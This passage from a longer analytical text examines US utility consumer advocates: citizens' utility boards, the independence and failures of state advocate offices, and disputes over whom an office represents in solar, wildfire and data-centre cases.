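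The idea came from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who wanted a group that was independent of politicians and could still afford experts. But a group that seeks a small contribution from each of a million households can easily spend more on postage than it raises. Nader noticed that utilities already mailed every customer a monthly bill, and that the envelope usually had room for another sheet at no extra postage. If the law required the utility to include a leaflet from the board, the board could ask every customer to join just as they were looking at their bill.

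Recruiting members through utility mailings worked well while it lasted. In San Diego, a board called the Utility Consumers' Action Network put messages in four of the local company's mailings and recruited 70,000 of the area's 850,000 households. The other 92 per cent didn't join, so cheap mailings don't end free riding, but they can bring in enough members to fund a board despite it. The San Diego board's largest annual budget, $340,000, came to less than $5 per member, or 40 cents per household in the area.

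The mailings ended because of a dispute that TURN started. In 1980 it complained that Pacific Gas and Electric was using the billing envelope, at customers' expense, to send newsletters with political content that suited its shareholders. The commission eventually decided to let TURN use the spare space in the envelope four times a year for two years. The company sued, and in February 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled in its favour by five votes to three, in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Public Utilities Commission of California*.

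The prevailing opinion held that freedom of speech includes a freedom not to speak. The commission was associating the company with views the company rejected by making it distribute an opponent's message. The company might feel forced to reply, or might tone down its own newsletters to avoid a quarrel. The order was also not neutral, because it gave space only to groups that opposed the company in rate cases. Commissions could still require neutral inserts such as legal notices.

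Critics thought this was an odd way to treat a monopoly. Utilities already had to send out announcements that they probably disliked, such as notices of refunds, and customers paid for the envelope, the bill and the stamp. The Court did not settle who owned the spare space. But the ruling took away the boards' main source of members. Givens describes how the four existing boards stood five years later:

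| Board | How it could reach customers by mail | Most members | Budget and staff in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | About 90 utility mailings, 1980–85 | At least 100,000 | About $250,000; 4 staff |
| San Diego | Four utility mailings | 70,000 | $150,000; 1.5 staff |
| Illinois | Utility bills until 1986, then state agencies' mailings | 170,000 | $1.7 million; 12 staff |
| Oregon | Never able to use utility bills | 20,000 | $50,000; 2 staff |

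The Illinois board recovered because a 1987 state law let it put leaflets in large mailings from state agencies. It chose vehicle registrations and income tax refunds, which went to about ten million households a year, counting repeat mailings. Slightly fewer than one in 200 responded. That brought in about 4,000 new members a month, just enough to replace those who left. On these figures, more than a quarter of the board's members left every year.

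The Illinois arrangement also made the board less independent than it looks. The board took no money from the state and its members elected its directors, but it relied on access to the state's mailings, which a later legislature could withdraw. By contrast, the directors of Wisconsin's board decided after 1986 that the 1979 law no longer offered enough benefits and reorganised the board as an ordinary private nonprofit.

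The boards were meant to be more accountable than an official advocate because members elected the directors, but elections cost money and need candidates. By 1991, neither San Diego's board nor Wisconsin's had held one since 1988. Staff with few resources had to choose between running an election and fighting a rate case. A board without elections is still somewhat accountable because it depends on people's willingness to pay dues, but members who leave don't have to say why.

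Oregon's board claimed savings of $318 for every dollar of dues by 1990, and Illinois's claimed more than $2 billion since 1985. These figures have all the problems of the official advocates' claims, and Givens, who reports them, is not neutral, because the director of the law centre that published the study had helped to found the San Diego board. The Illinois board seldom persuaded the commission in those years and usually won in court. Those wins came from legal skill and the right to appeal, which official advocates also tend to have, rather than from popular pressure.

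San Diego's board has a better claim to have used both. It spent three years opposing a merger between the local electric company and Southern California Edison, presenting expert argument in the hearing and organising thousands of customers outside it. The commission rejected the merger in May 1991, which few people had expected when the companies proposed it. The board had allies among local civic leaders, so it can't take all the credit. But a typical official advocate can't easily organise a campaign, and a typical volunteer group can't easily afford three years of litigation, so neither could have done the same work alone.

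Stein regards privately run bodies as fundamentally different from proxy advocates, even where they do similar work. For customers, that distinction may matter less than where the money comes from. The Illinois board had enough money to operate like a public advocate office, with a professional staff and regular appeals. Oregon's board had similar legal authority but a budget of $50,000, and volunteers did nearly 70 per cent of its legal work.

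### Do official advocates crowd out volunteers?

A public advocate office could weaken volunteer intervenors. People may stop giving to a consumer group if they think the state already pays someone to do its work. A commission with discretion over whom to admit might turn a group away because it thinks the official advocate represents the group's members well enough. Journalists who want a comment on a rate increase may call only the office.

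An advocate office could also make volunteers more effective. If it has the staff to send hundreds of data requests, it can get documents into the record that a small group can use in its own argument. If the office pays for an expert on the return on equity, the group can spend its money on something else. In Gormley's terms, the office would handle the complex issues and leave the simple and divisive ones to volunteers.

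Nobody has measured which effect is larger, but there is little sign that official advocates drive volunteers away altogether. Gormley studied the states in the late 1970s, when many were setting up offices, and found public intervenors of the two kinds very active in three-quarters of them. TURN has operated for more than 50 years, most of that time alongside one of the country's largest official advocates. Offices could still discourage some volunteers without these examples showing it, because a state with a strong consumer movement is likely to have both an office and active volunteers. TURN, for example, might have more members if the Public Advocates Office did not exist.

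Oregon's board had no separate consumer office to compete with, yet its membership fell from 20,000 in 1989 to 10,000 two years later, after it stopped sending canvassers door to door. This is a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that volunteer groups are short of money mainly because recruiting members is expensive and people can benefit without paying, and both problems would remain if an official office closed.

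Where official advocates and volunteer intervenors both exist, each can make up for some of the other's failures. After Florida's office signed the 2021 settlement with Florida Power & Light, only volunteer groups were left to challenge it. California's water cases attract little attention, and the Public Advocates Office is usually the only party representing customers in them.

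## What keeps an office independent, and how do offices fail?

When a public advocate office is the only party representing customers, few people will notice if it stops doing its job, and some powerful people may welcome it. The utility would face a weaker opponent, the commission would have less evidence to address, and a governor who wants a new power plant would have one fewer critic. States try to protect their offices with rules about where the office sits in government, who can dismiss its head, which jobs the head may hold, and who funds it. These rules help, but South Carolina's office had most of them when it failed.

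### Where the office sits

In their 2026 count, Duncan and colleagues classed 30 of 56 offices as state agencies, but they did not separate those that stand alone from those inside a utility commission, which is the distinction that matters most. Stein's survey of state laws as of about 2011 does separate them.

| Location | States, about 2011 | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere in the executive branch | 18 | Free of the commission; can build its own expertise | A governor or department head may control it |
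| Attorney general | 15 | Usually elected, so the governor can't dismiss them | May also have to defend the commission; may lack utility experts |
| Inside the commission | 10 | Can share experts, lawyers and support staff | Argues before the agency that may hire, fire and fund it |
| Citizens' utility board | 3 | Members choose the leaders | Has to keep recruiting members |
| Legislature | 2 | Free of the governor | Utilities can lobby the legislators who oversee it |

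These figures add up to 48 for only 45 states, so Stein probably counted a few offices twice. A survey of laws can also count offices that have stopped working. Stein's includes Georgia's office, which lost its funding in 2008, and South Carolina's consumer affairs department, which lost its role in rate cases in 2004.

Missouri tried the riskiest arrangement, in which the utility commission's general counsel had to represent the public while also serving as the commission's own lawyer. In 1943 the state's Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not intervene for consumers instead, because the law reserved that right for the general counsel. Customers therefore depended on a lawyer who also represented the body deciding their cases. The legislature eventually recognised the conflict and moved the work to a separate office.

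An office inside a commission can still be strong, as California's is. But Stein notes that California's commission separated the advocates from its other staff voluntarily, that the two groups may be in closer contact than it appears, and that there is no record of anyone suing to enforce the separation.

### Who can dismiss the head

According to Stein, governors appointed the advocate in 17 states and lower executive officials did so in another seven. Of the ten offices inside commissions, governors chose the heads of six and the commissions chose the other four. Legislatures appointed the advocate in two states. Attorneys general appointed most of the advocates who worked in their offices.

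The power to dismiss probably matters more than the power to appoint. Suppose a governor has promised voters a new gas plant, and the advocate's expert concludes that customers don't need it. The governor can dismiss an at-will advocate before the expert testifies, but an advocate with two years left in a fixed term can still put the expert on the stand. In Stein's survey, only 13 states had fixed terms, ranging from two to six years, and six states had laws that let the appointer dismiss the advocate at will.

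A commentary in the Addison Independent, a Vermont newspaper, recommends the system used in Connecticut, Maine and New Hampshire. The governor appoints the advocate for a term that overlaps two governors' terms, and can dismiss the advocate only for cause, such as misconduct. This also makes a timid or lazy advocate hard to remove. The protection weakens near the end of the term, when an advocate who wants reappointment has to please the governor.

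States also restrict the jobs and investments an advocate may have. Nebraska bans advocates from owning shares in regulated companies, Connecticut limits their later work in the industry, and Ohio forbids them any second job. In Texas, nobody can hold the post if they or their spouse work for a utility trade association. Nebraska was less strict about outside work. In 2011 the contact details for its advocate led to a private law firm whose services included utility rate negotiation and litigation.

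Strict limits on industry ties shrink the pool of qualified candidates, because most people who understand ratemaking learned it at a utility, at a commission or in a law firm that works for one of them. A state may struggle to fill a post that pays a government salary if it also bans the advocate from working in the industry for years afterwards. Several states require experience in the field, which makes it harder for a governor to appoint an unqualified friend, but the most experienced candidates are also the most likely to have industry ties.

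### Who pays

An office gets its money in one of three ways. A few statutes set a fixed amount, such as Alabama's $250,000 a year, which loses value to inflation. More often, the legislature votes the office a budget, or the law lets it collect a levy from utilities, which pass the cost on to customers.

The largest budgets in Stein's survey came from levies. Connecticut, Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania all had levies and budgets above $2 million. A levy also removes one excuse for cutting the office, since a cut doesn't help balance the state budget. But in many states the legislature still decides how much the office may spend.

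The worst arrangement is for the commission to control the advocate's budget. An advocate with a bigger budget files more evidence, and the commission has to answer it, so commissioners have a reason to keep that budget small. Colorado's office got its money through the commission's budget when Stein wrote, and Delaware's drew on the commission's fund.

### Does independence lower rates?

Stein argues that state offices represent consumers best when they are "independent from political influence." The evidence is mainly one 1989 study of telephone rates by Robert Mayer and colleagues. Customers did best in states with an independent counsel and less well where the advocate was the attorney general or a division of the commission. There was no statistically significant difference between those last two.

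Stein's explanation is that when the advocate is a division of the commission, the commission both supervises it and judges its cases. An attorney general may lack technical staff, and may have to defend the commission in court while the advocate is criticising it. By 2012 many attorneys general had hired technical consultants, so Stein expected them to do better than they had in 1989.

The argument is sensible, but one study of telephone rates gives it only limited support. The study also has the problem that Fremeth and colleagues tried to solve with ombudsmen, which is that a state that cares more about consumers may both create an independent office and appoint tougher commissioners.

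Stein defines an independent office as one that is autonomous from the utility commission. An advocate in a separate agency would meet that definition even if the governor could dismiss them at any time, which would leave them open to political influence. The 1989 study therefore gives some reason to keep the advocate out of the commission and away from the attorney general, but it offers little evidence on whether fixed terms or protection from dismissal lower utility bills.

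### Vermont's evaluation of itself

Vermont could have produced better evidence in 2015, when its legislature ordered the Department of Public Service to report on how to improve the structure and effectiveness of its public advocacy division. The department also plans the state's energy policy. The governor appoints its commissioner, who appoints the director of public advocacy. Residents had complained for years that this system favoured utilities, most recently over a gas pipeline. Vermont Public's *Public Service Commissioner Stripped Reform Proposals From Self-Assessment Report* (2016) reports that the commissioner removed proposals for reform. The broadcaster obtained drafts of the department's report through a public records request.

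Wayne Jortner, a member of the department's staff, did the research, using written comments, about 30 hours of interviews with experts, four public hearings and a review of other states' systems. The most common criticism he heard was that the department's positions "appear to be politically determined." James Dumont, a lawyer with decades of experience before Vermont's regulators, wrote that the advocacy lawyers' client was legally the commissioner, and that in some major cases the governor's wishes had overridden the professional staff's judgement. Many of the experts thought that whom the advocate really represented depended largely on the chain of command. According to an early draft, the vast majority of them still saw substantial advantages in Vermont's structure.

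Jortner's draft of 7 January 2016 concluded that the department was doing the job the law gave it. It then offered several reforms that legislators could consider if they wanted a more independent advocate:

- a term of office that did not depend on elections
- a ban on dismissing the advocate except for cause
- a more open process for settlements, copied from Maine
- funding for volunteer intervenors
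- a clearer legal statement of whom the advocate serves.

The department had planned to publish the next day, but its commissioner, Chris Recchia, delayed the release. On a later draft he wrote "Independence from whom??" next to a section on separating the advocate from the state's political hierarchy, and the section was later removed. The final report in February made no specific recommendations. It found no sign that the structure created any real conflict of interest, and no "inherently better model" for Vermont's customers.

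Recchia denied softening the report. He said that the research had never identified the structure as the problem, that the final version summarised the critics' themes, and that he had told legislators they would have to change the law if they wanted an independent ratepayer advocate. Some of this is fair, since Jortner's draft also placed the responsibility on the legislature. But Dumont's letter was missing from the report and the department's website until he complained to a Senate committee. Recchia called the omission a mistake.

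The evaluation did not establish any link between an office's structure and what customers save. It relied on comments, interviews and hearings, which can show what people think of a structure but not whether bills are lower under it. The early draft mentioned savings of "billions of dollars" in California, but that estimate was for the state's payments to volunteer intervenors. The final report's conclusion that no model is better is therefore weak evidence that structure makes no difference. The editing is more informative than that conclusion, because the legislature had asked whether the advocate needed more independence, and the official who would have lost control of the advocate decided what the answer should include.

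An AARP report was harsher. It reviewed eight years of the department's cases and found repeated settlements that were very generous to utilities, according to VermontBiz's *AARP report calls for better ratepayer representation*. AARP wanted the legislature to replace the division with an independent office. AARP is not neutral, because it intervenes in rate cases itself. A settlement that looks generous to a utility can also be better for customers than the ruling they would otherwise have got.

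### South Carolina gives its advocate two clients

South Carolina's failure had nothing to do with who could dismiss the advocate. Until 2004 the state's Department of Consumer Affairs argued for customers in rate cases. A law passed that year gave the role to a new agency, the Office of Regulatory Staff, and told it to represent the "public interest". The law defined this as a balance of three things, which the law firm Burr & Forman (2024) sets out in a presentation:

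- the concerns of people who use utility services
- economic development and jobs
- the "financial integrity" of the state's utilities, and continued investment in their facilities.

The new office was well protected by the usual tests. The *South Carolina Code of Laws* shows that the 2004 law made the office a separate agency and barred it from sharing a location with the commission. The director serves for six years, and the governor can remove a director only for cause or incapacity. The director cannot be associated with a business that the commission regulates. The office is automatically a party to every case unless it chooses to stay out.

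But an office with this mandate could follow the law and still not take the customers' side. Suppose its auditors find that a power station is far over budget. Opposing the extra cost would help customers, but two of the three items in the definition would count against it, because it would weaken the utility's finances and might end a project that employs thousands of people. A utility commission already has to balance these interests, so the state had two agencies doing that and none arguing only for customers.

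The power station was V.C. Summer, where South Carolina Electric & Gas and a state-owned partner were building two nuclear reactors. A state law, the Base Load Review Act, let the company raise rates to pay for the reactors before they produced any power. The partners abandoned the project in 2017. In a news story that the SC Small Business Chamber of Commerce republished, Dukes Scott, who then ran the Office of Regulatory Staff, described his job as "a balancing process" and added, "A lot of people don't know I have that utility obligation." One legislator suggested bringing back a full-time consumer advocate for rate cases.

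The legislature changed the mandate in June 2018. It removed economic development and the utilities' financial integrity, but retained "continued investment in and maintenance of utility facilities" to keep service reliable. The same act, South Carolina General Assembly's *H4375*, provided for the repeal of the Base Load Review Act's rate provisions once the lawsuits over the reactors had ended. Bellune (2018) reported that by September the office's new director, Nannette Edwards, was saying it now represented only the public and ratepayers. That was a slight exaggeration because of the investment clause, though customers also benefit from well-maintained facilities. The office was then preparing to argue that customers should not have to pay most of the $4.7 billion in abandoned construction costs. The head of the Small Business Chamber, who had criticized the company and the commission,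 praised the office's work.

The office kept its protections against dismissal and pressure from the commission throughout, so they can't explain why it changed. The new mandate is one explanation, but the office also had a new director and the support of a furious public, and either might have made it bolder under the old law. The 2004 mandate left customers without an official whose duty was to say, year after year, that they bore the risk. But it did not cause the project to collapse, and even a single-minded advocate would have struggled against a law that let the company charge customers for unfinished reactors.

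In May 2025 the state changed the office's work again. South Carolina General Assembly's *H3309* (2025), the Energy Security Act, kept the 2018 mandate almost word for word and authorised extra staff. The office must now hire an independent analyst to monitor any utility construction project with a budget of $500 million or more, which is the kind of check that V.C. Summer needed. A separate Division of Consumer Advocacy also represents consumers in utility matters, and a state committee must review that work every year.

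Other parts of the act are less reassuring. Electric companies can now ask to adjust their rates every year, which gives the office more cases to examine. The office must also write a ten-year energy plan in consultation with utilities and other groups, and may later have to judge projects that its plan recommended. When it negotiates a settlement, it must consider the requirements that apply to the commission. This may do no more than stop the office from signing agreements the commission would have to reject, but it could also lead the office to do more of the balancing that the 2018 amendment reduced.

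### Georgia closes its office to save money

Georgia's Consumers' Utility Counsel was created in the 1970s, according to Inside Climate News' *Georgia Hasn’t Had a Consumer Advocate for Electric Ratepayers for 18 Years*, although Holburn and Vanden Bergh date its law to 1981. The office ended in 2008, when Governor Sonny Perdue ordered budget cuts across the state government during the financial crisis. The state could end it by cutting its funding, without deciding that customers no longer needed a lawyer.

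*Lawmakers try to revive utility consumer advocate* (The Current, 2025) reports that some of the Georgia commission's own staff now argue for the public interest, and that officials there say this is enough. These staff also have to consider the company, however. Georgia's five commissioners are elected, which should give them a reason to listen to customers, but elections were an unreliable substitute for an advocate too. Georgia Power's bills rose four times between January 2023 and March 2024, while customers had no advocate and elections for the commission were on hold (The Current, 2024).

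Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican state senator, thought there "might be a correlation" between the increases and the lack of an advocate. The increases alone don't prove it, since Florida has an advocate and its largest utility won big increases too. They did revive interest in the office, though the bills to restore it have all failed:

| Year | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Senate Bill 457: a counsel appointed by the governor | Passed the Senate, failed in the House |
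| 2025 | Senate Bill 94: a counsel under the attorney general | Approved by a Senate committee in February |
| 2026 | A revised Senate Bill 94 | Approved by the committee again, then died |
| 2026 | An amendment adding the counsel to another bill | Ruled out of order |

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported the appointment plan in the 2024 bill. The Cobb County Courier's *Rebirth of Georgia consumer utility watchdog pushed in bipartisan state Senate legislation* (2025) described the second version, which would have put the counsel under the attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor. That version had 16 Democratic and eight Republican sponsors, according to the Georgia General Assembly's bill-tracking page, *SB94* (2026). Two senators then tried to attach the office to House Bill 998, but the text of their amendment is marked "out of order" (Georgia General Assembly,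 2026). Robert Baker, a former commissioner who has campaigned for the office since retiring in 2011, told the Senate committee in February 2026 that he had "been frustrated for 15 years."

In November 2026, before the legislature acted, anger over power bills helped Democrats win a majority on the commission for the first time in more than 20 years (Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*). The new majority may well be harder on Georgia Power, but it will still need evidence to support lower rates, which will have to come from its own staff or from volunteers.

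Georgia is also a partial exception to the idea that offices are hard to remove. Two years after Holburn and Vanden Bergh reported that they knew of no repeals, the state effectively eliminated its office through the budget. A bill to restore it failed 18 years later, despite having two dozen sponsors. The same obstacles that protect an existing office seem to make it hard to bring one back.

### Ohio and New Jersey

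Ohio's office lost much of its budget even though it was funded by a levy on utilities, which might have protected Georgia's office from the financial crisis. Ohio's consumers' counsel also answered to a governing board instead of directly to the governor. In 2011 the state's budget law cut the counsel's spending limit by about a third, from roughly $8.5 million a year to $5.6 million. Taxpayers saved nothing because utilities paid for the office. If the utilities passed on the whole reduction, it saved each of Ohio's 4.6 million households about 60 cents a year.

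The legislature also banned the office from running a call centre for complaints and had it send callers to the commission's. This was reasonable in that the state had been paying for two. But an advocate learns from complaints what is going wrong, and Stein thinks they help keep an office in touch with the people it represents. Ohio's office kept its right to appear in every case and to appeal. Fremeth and colleagues recorded only whether each state had an advocate law, so their measure would not distinguish Ohio before the cut from Ohio after it.

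New Jersey has abolished its Public Advocate twice. A 1974 law created it as a cabinet department. Besides its work on utilities, it represented psychiatric patients and went to court over zoning rules that kept poorer families out of the suburbs. The state closed it in 1994, brought it back under a 2005 law and closed it again in 2010. Democratic governors signed both laws that created the department, and Republican governors who wanted to save money signed both laws that abolished it. Any protection the laws gave the department from later governments lasted 20 years the first time and five the second.

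Both times the state closed the department, it moved the utility lawyers elsewhere, and they still represent customers as the Division of Rate Counsel. Their narrow job may have protected them, since an advocate who sues towns and state agencies makes enemies throughout government, while one who opposes rate increases mostly annoys utilities. But Georgia's counsel also had a narrow job, and it didn't survive. New Jersey's history suggests only that a state should think hard before making one office responsible for every underrepresented group, because the office's unpopular work can endanger the rest.

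### The warning signs

None of these states said it was taking the utilities' side, and all of them kept something that looked like consumer representation. South Carolina had an office in every case, Georgia had commission staff, and Ohio's counsel kept all its rights at hearings. Checking only whether a state has an advocate will therefore miss most failures.

A change in the mandate is a better sign, especially a new duty to consider the utility's finances or to plan projects that the office will later have to judge. So is a budget cut that saves the state little or nothing. Another sign is the argument, made by supporters of the status quo in Georgia, that the commission's staff already do the work. That may be true of running a call centre, but it is less likely to be true of arguing a rate case, because staff who serve the whole public interest can't take one side. A superior who can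 rewrite the findings of the advocate's staff, as in Vermont, is also a sign.

Any of these changes can have an innocent explanation, so what the office does afterwards is better evidence. If it joins fewer rate cases, hires fewer experts or regularly agrees to larger rate increases than the commission's staff recommended, the change has probably hurt customers. Few states publish these figures in a form that lets outsiders compare one year with the next, and an office under pressure has little reason to volunteer them.

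The damage also tends to appear long after the decision. South Carolina changed its advocate's mandate 13 years before the reactors failed. Georgia closed its office 15 years before Georgia Power's bills began the series of increases that revived the campaign for the office. By then, the governor who ordered the cuts had been out of power for 12 years.

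## Whom does the office speak for when the public disagrees?

A public advocate office may have millions of clients, and on some questions a gain for one is a loss for another. The head of the office therefore can't settle what to argue by asking the client, as a private lawyer can. Legislatures have to decide whom the office represents, and they have made different choices.

Most laws name all utility customers as the client, and others name only the smaller ones. Some also tell the office what to do when its clients disagree. Maine's law, as Katz and Schneider describe it, puts low-income customers first, then other households, then small businesses, then anyone else the advocate finds "inadequately represented". New Jersey's law directs the office towards "those consumers whose interests would otherwise be inadequately represented". The broadest mandate is the public interest at large,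 which South Carolina's office had until 2018.

### One dispute under five mandates

Suppose 50,000 of the invented utility's 500,000 customers are households with solar panels. Each sends 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year to the grid and gets a credit at the retail price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each kilowatt-hour saves the utility only 8 cents, because the utility still has to maintain the wires. Each solar household therefore receives $480 a year more than its power saves. The other 450,000 customers cover the $24 million total by paying about $53 each a year. The commission proposes to cut the credit to 8 cents.

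| Whom the office represents | What it would probably argue |
|---|---|
| All customers | No obvious position, since solar owners would lose the $24 million that the others gain |
| Households only | No obvious position, since there are households on both sides |
| Low-income customers first | Cut the credit, if poorer households seldom own panels |
| Whoever lacks other representation | Cut the credit, if solar companies have already sent lawyers |
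| The public interest | Either, depending on how it weighs cleaner power against lower bills |

An office for all customers could side with the majority, the 450,000, but by that rule it would support almost any charge on a minority. Limiting the office to households, the most common way to narrow a mandate, settles disputes between homes and factories, but it doesn't help here because both sides are households.

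### Rooftop solar in California

California has had this dispute on a much larger scale. Under the state's older tariffs, solar owners got roughly the retail price for the power they exported. The utility commission found that this was 3.8 to 5.4 times what the power was worth, and in 2022 it adopted lower credits for new solar customers. People who already had panels kept the old terms for up to 20 years. Three environmental groups sued, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the new tariff in March 2026 in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission*.

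The state's Public Advocates Office wanted to shorten that period. Its mission, according to Skinner (2025), in *Driving Down Rates and Utility Wildfire Spending*, is to get the lowest possible rates consistent with safety, reliability and the state's climate goals, with an emphasis on households and small businesses. A fact sheet, the Public Advocates Office's *Rooftop solar incentive to cost customers without solar an estimated $8.5 billion* (2024), put the burden on other customers at 21 to 27 per cent of the average bill for a household without panels. The office calculated it this way:

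**Cost shift = solar customers' bill savings − costs the utilities avoid**

The office proposed moving existing panel owners to the newer terms after ten years, or when they sold the house. In May 2025 its director, Serizawa, supported a bill that would have applied the newer terms to people who bought a home with panels (*AB 942 (Calderon)*, 2025). The volunteer group TURN also supported it, according to Canary Media.

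The solar industry's association, CALSSA, accused the office of repeating the utilities' talking points. The office's clients also included the two million customers who had invested $40 billion on terms the state had promised them. The association said 60 per cent of those affected were low-, working- or middle-class. EWG's *Environmental and consumer coalition urges legislators to reject Assembly Bill 942* (2025) reports that a coalition opposing the bill included consumer and economic justice groups as well as environmental ones.

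CALSSA also disputed how the office calculated the cost shift. The office counted all of a solar owner's bill savings, including savings on power that the household used itself and never sent to the grid. In the invented case, suppose each solar household also uses 4,000 kilowatt-hours straight from its panels. The utility loses 20 cents of revenue on each of those kilowatt-hours and avoids 8 cents of cost, so the office's method would double the cost shift to $48 million. CALSSA argued that using your own solar power is no different from insulating your house, which you aren't charged for. The office answered that the cost of the wires stays the same and somebody has to pay it. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two sides disagree about whether a household owes a share of the grid's cost because it is connected or because it buys power.

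Legislators had three estimates, according to pv magazine USA's *Controversial rooftop solar bill glides through California's appropriations committee* (2025). The office estimated a cost of $8.5 billion, and Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at Berkeley, estimated about $4 billion. A consultant's report with the solar association found a benefit of $1.5 billion to customers generally. The commission's findings and Borenstein's estimate both suggest that customers without panels are paying something extra, so the office was probably right that there was a cost. Its estimate of the size is less well supported, because Borenstein shared its view of the problem but got less than half its figure.

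No estimate could settle whether the state should keep its promise to existing owners. A Senate committee decided that it should, and in July 2025 it removed the part of AB 942 that threatened their net metering contracts, according to CALSSA's *Senate Energy Committee Amends Controversial AB 942 to Protect Net Metering Contracts*. By late August the bill dealt only with climate credits, as LegiScan's *CA AB942* (2025) shows.

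### Burying power lines

An advocate for low rates may also resist spending on safety. After its equipment caused devastating wildfires, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) asked to bury about 2,000 miles of power lines over four years for $5.9 billion, or roughly $3 million a mile. The Public Advocates Office doubted that the company could bury that many miles that quickly. It favoured burying lines in the most dangerous places and putting insulated covers on overhead lines elsewhere. In November 2023 the commission approved 1,230 miles of burial and 778 miles of covered line. Baker (2023), then the office's director, welcomed the decision and wrote that burial was the most effective way to reduce wildfire risk but also the slowest and most expensive.

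The office supported the commission's plan to scale back the burial of PG&E's power lines, but the leaders of an electrical workers' union and the state's firefighters' association objected. In *Undergrounding PG&E wires makes sense* (IBEW 1245, 2023), they argued that burying lines cuts the risk of ignition by nearly 98 per cent, compared with only 65 per cent for covering them. PG&E's chief executive claimed a moral obligation to eliminate wildfire risk, according to *PG&E's plan to bury power lines and prevent wildfires faces opposition* (Beam, 2023).

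The office could accept those percentages and still prefer covers. Baker said covering a line costs about a third as much as burying it. So $3 million could bury one mile, removing 98 per cent of its risk, or cover three miles, removing 65 per cent of the risk on each. If the miles are equally dangerous, covering three prevents about twice as many fires. Burial is the better use of the money only on a mile at least twice as dangerous as the alternatives. But a family beside a covered line still faces 35 per cent of the original risk, compared with 2 per cent if the company buries it. The office weighs the interests of customers as a group, so that family may reasonably want a different advocate.

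The argument is now about how much extra weight to give the worst fires. A 2022 law created a faster process for approving ten-year programmes to bury power lines, and the commission compares each project's benefits with its costs. The three largest electric utilities, PG&E, Southern California Edison and SDG&E, asked in their *Joint Application of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2026) to choose their own methods of weighting extreme losses. The Public Advocates Office (2026) replied in an August brief that PG&E's method could multiply the value of preventing a very large fire by up to about 7.5, and that SDG&E's multiplier had no upper limit and could easily exceed 20.

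Suppose burying a line costs $30 million and removes a 1 per cent chance of a fire that would do $1 billion of damage.

| Weight on the fire | Value of preventing it | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 0.33 |
| 7.5 times | $75 million | 2.5 |
| 20 times | $200 million | 6.7 |

The same project costs more than its benefits are worth in the first row and far less in the third. The office wants the commission to use no extra weight until it has developed one method for all three companies. The utilities reply that the commission's existing rules let each of them choose, and that the differences reflect their systems and risks. The office finds it implausible that people in San Diego fear large fires so much more than PG&E's customers do.

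The office had arguments besides low rates, and some allies who live with the risk. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2026), a volunteer intervenor from Ramona in southern California, also opposed giving the utilities this freedom. It pointed out that they earn a profit of about 10 per cent on capital investment and so have a reason to favour expensive projects. According to the office, even with no extra weight, the benefits of burial would still exceed the costs on 10,634 miles of PG&E's overhead line.

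Even so, giving disasters no extra weight is a choice about how much people fear them. The office conceded in the same brief that the public is probably averse to wildfire losses, so the true weight is probably above one. Its interim rule would tend to undervalue burying power lines, much as the utilities' methods may overvalue it. Customers already pay a lot for fire prevention. Ava Community Energy's *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) identifies it as the main reason PG&E's spending on local power lines has risen. The office can show how much fire prevention adds to a bill, but it has no comparable figure for how much more its clients would pay to avoid a catastrophe.

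### New power lines for data centres

Data centres are an easier case for an office that represents households. Suppose the invented utility spends $500 million on lines and substations for one data centre. At the 7.4 per cent rate of return used earlier, and with the cost spread over 40 years, this adds $49.5 million a year to the revenue requirement before tax. If the data centre never opens and the commission leaves the plant in the rate base, the other customers each pay $99 a year. If it opens but uses half the power its owner requested, and the owner pays only for the power used, the other customers each pay about $50 a year.

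Ohio's utility commission ruled on this risk in July 2025. AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus, had stopped accepting new data centres because their requests exceeded what its network could supply. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents residential customers, joined the company and the commission's staff in a settlement that required data centres to commit to paying before the company built for them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed it. Their trade association, the Data Center Coalition, argued that the terms discriminated against data centres because they would not apply to other large customers.

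The commission largely adopted the settlement. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they will need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. In the invented case, that would cut the most each other customer could owe during those years from $99 to about $15, provided the data centre could pay.

The Ohio office could easily take this position because the technology companies were not its clients. An office that represented all customers would have had both Amazon and the households as clients, and might have had to stay neutral or seek terms both could accept. The technology companies hardly needed such an office's help, but a small manufacturer facing similar terms might have.

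The data centre's twelve-year commitment is also much shorter than the life of the equipment. If the data centre closed when the commitment ended, $350 million of the hypothetical plant would still be in the rate base. Some of the customers who would have to pay for it are now children or live in another state, so they can't complain to the office today.

### A narrow client or a broad one?

One argument for giving the office a narrow client is that outsiders can then tell whether it is doing its job. If its duty is to keep household bills down, a legislator can ask what it opposed, what the commission allowed and what households paid. An office that represents the public interest is harder to judge because it can justify almost any position, or taking no position at all.

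Having a clear client also helps the office resist pressure. In 2013 Connecticut officials proposed auctioning more than 800,000 household electricity accounts to private suppliers, expecting to raise up to $100 million for the state budget. Katz, then the state's consumer counsel, opposed the governor's plan because it would have moved households to unregulated companies without their choosing it. She recalled that, once her staff had discussed what was best for consumers, "it wasn't a close call", though the decision would have been much harder for an official who also had to consider the state's deficit.

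Organised groups have more influence over an office that has to balance interests, because they are the ones who show up to describe theirs. The solar companies, the electrical workers and the technology companies could all explain what they wanted. An office with a narrow mandate to represent households has a reason to listen to these groups and still refuse them. It may not refuse them, though, because households can disagree and the office has to decide which ones to believe.

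Supporters of a broad mandate worry that an office judged by customers' bills would neglect other harms. It could lower this year's bills by opposing maintenance, and its annual report would leave out the customers affected by the resulting failures. It could also ignore pollution, or the safety of people who live near a power line but buy their electricity elsewhere.

Part of this problem comes from measuring bills over too short a time. Suppose a utility can save $10 million by postponing repairs that will then cost $25 million in ten years. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, the later repairs cost about $15 million in today's money, so an office that cared about customers' bills over the whole decade would oppose the delay. A legislature could require the office to make that calculation without asking it to represent the whole public. The result would still depend on the discount rate, and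 advocates who want to announce a bill cut would have a reason to choose a high one.

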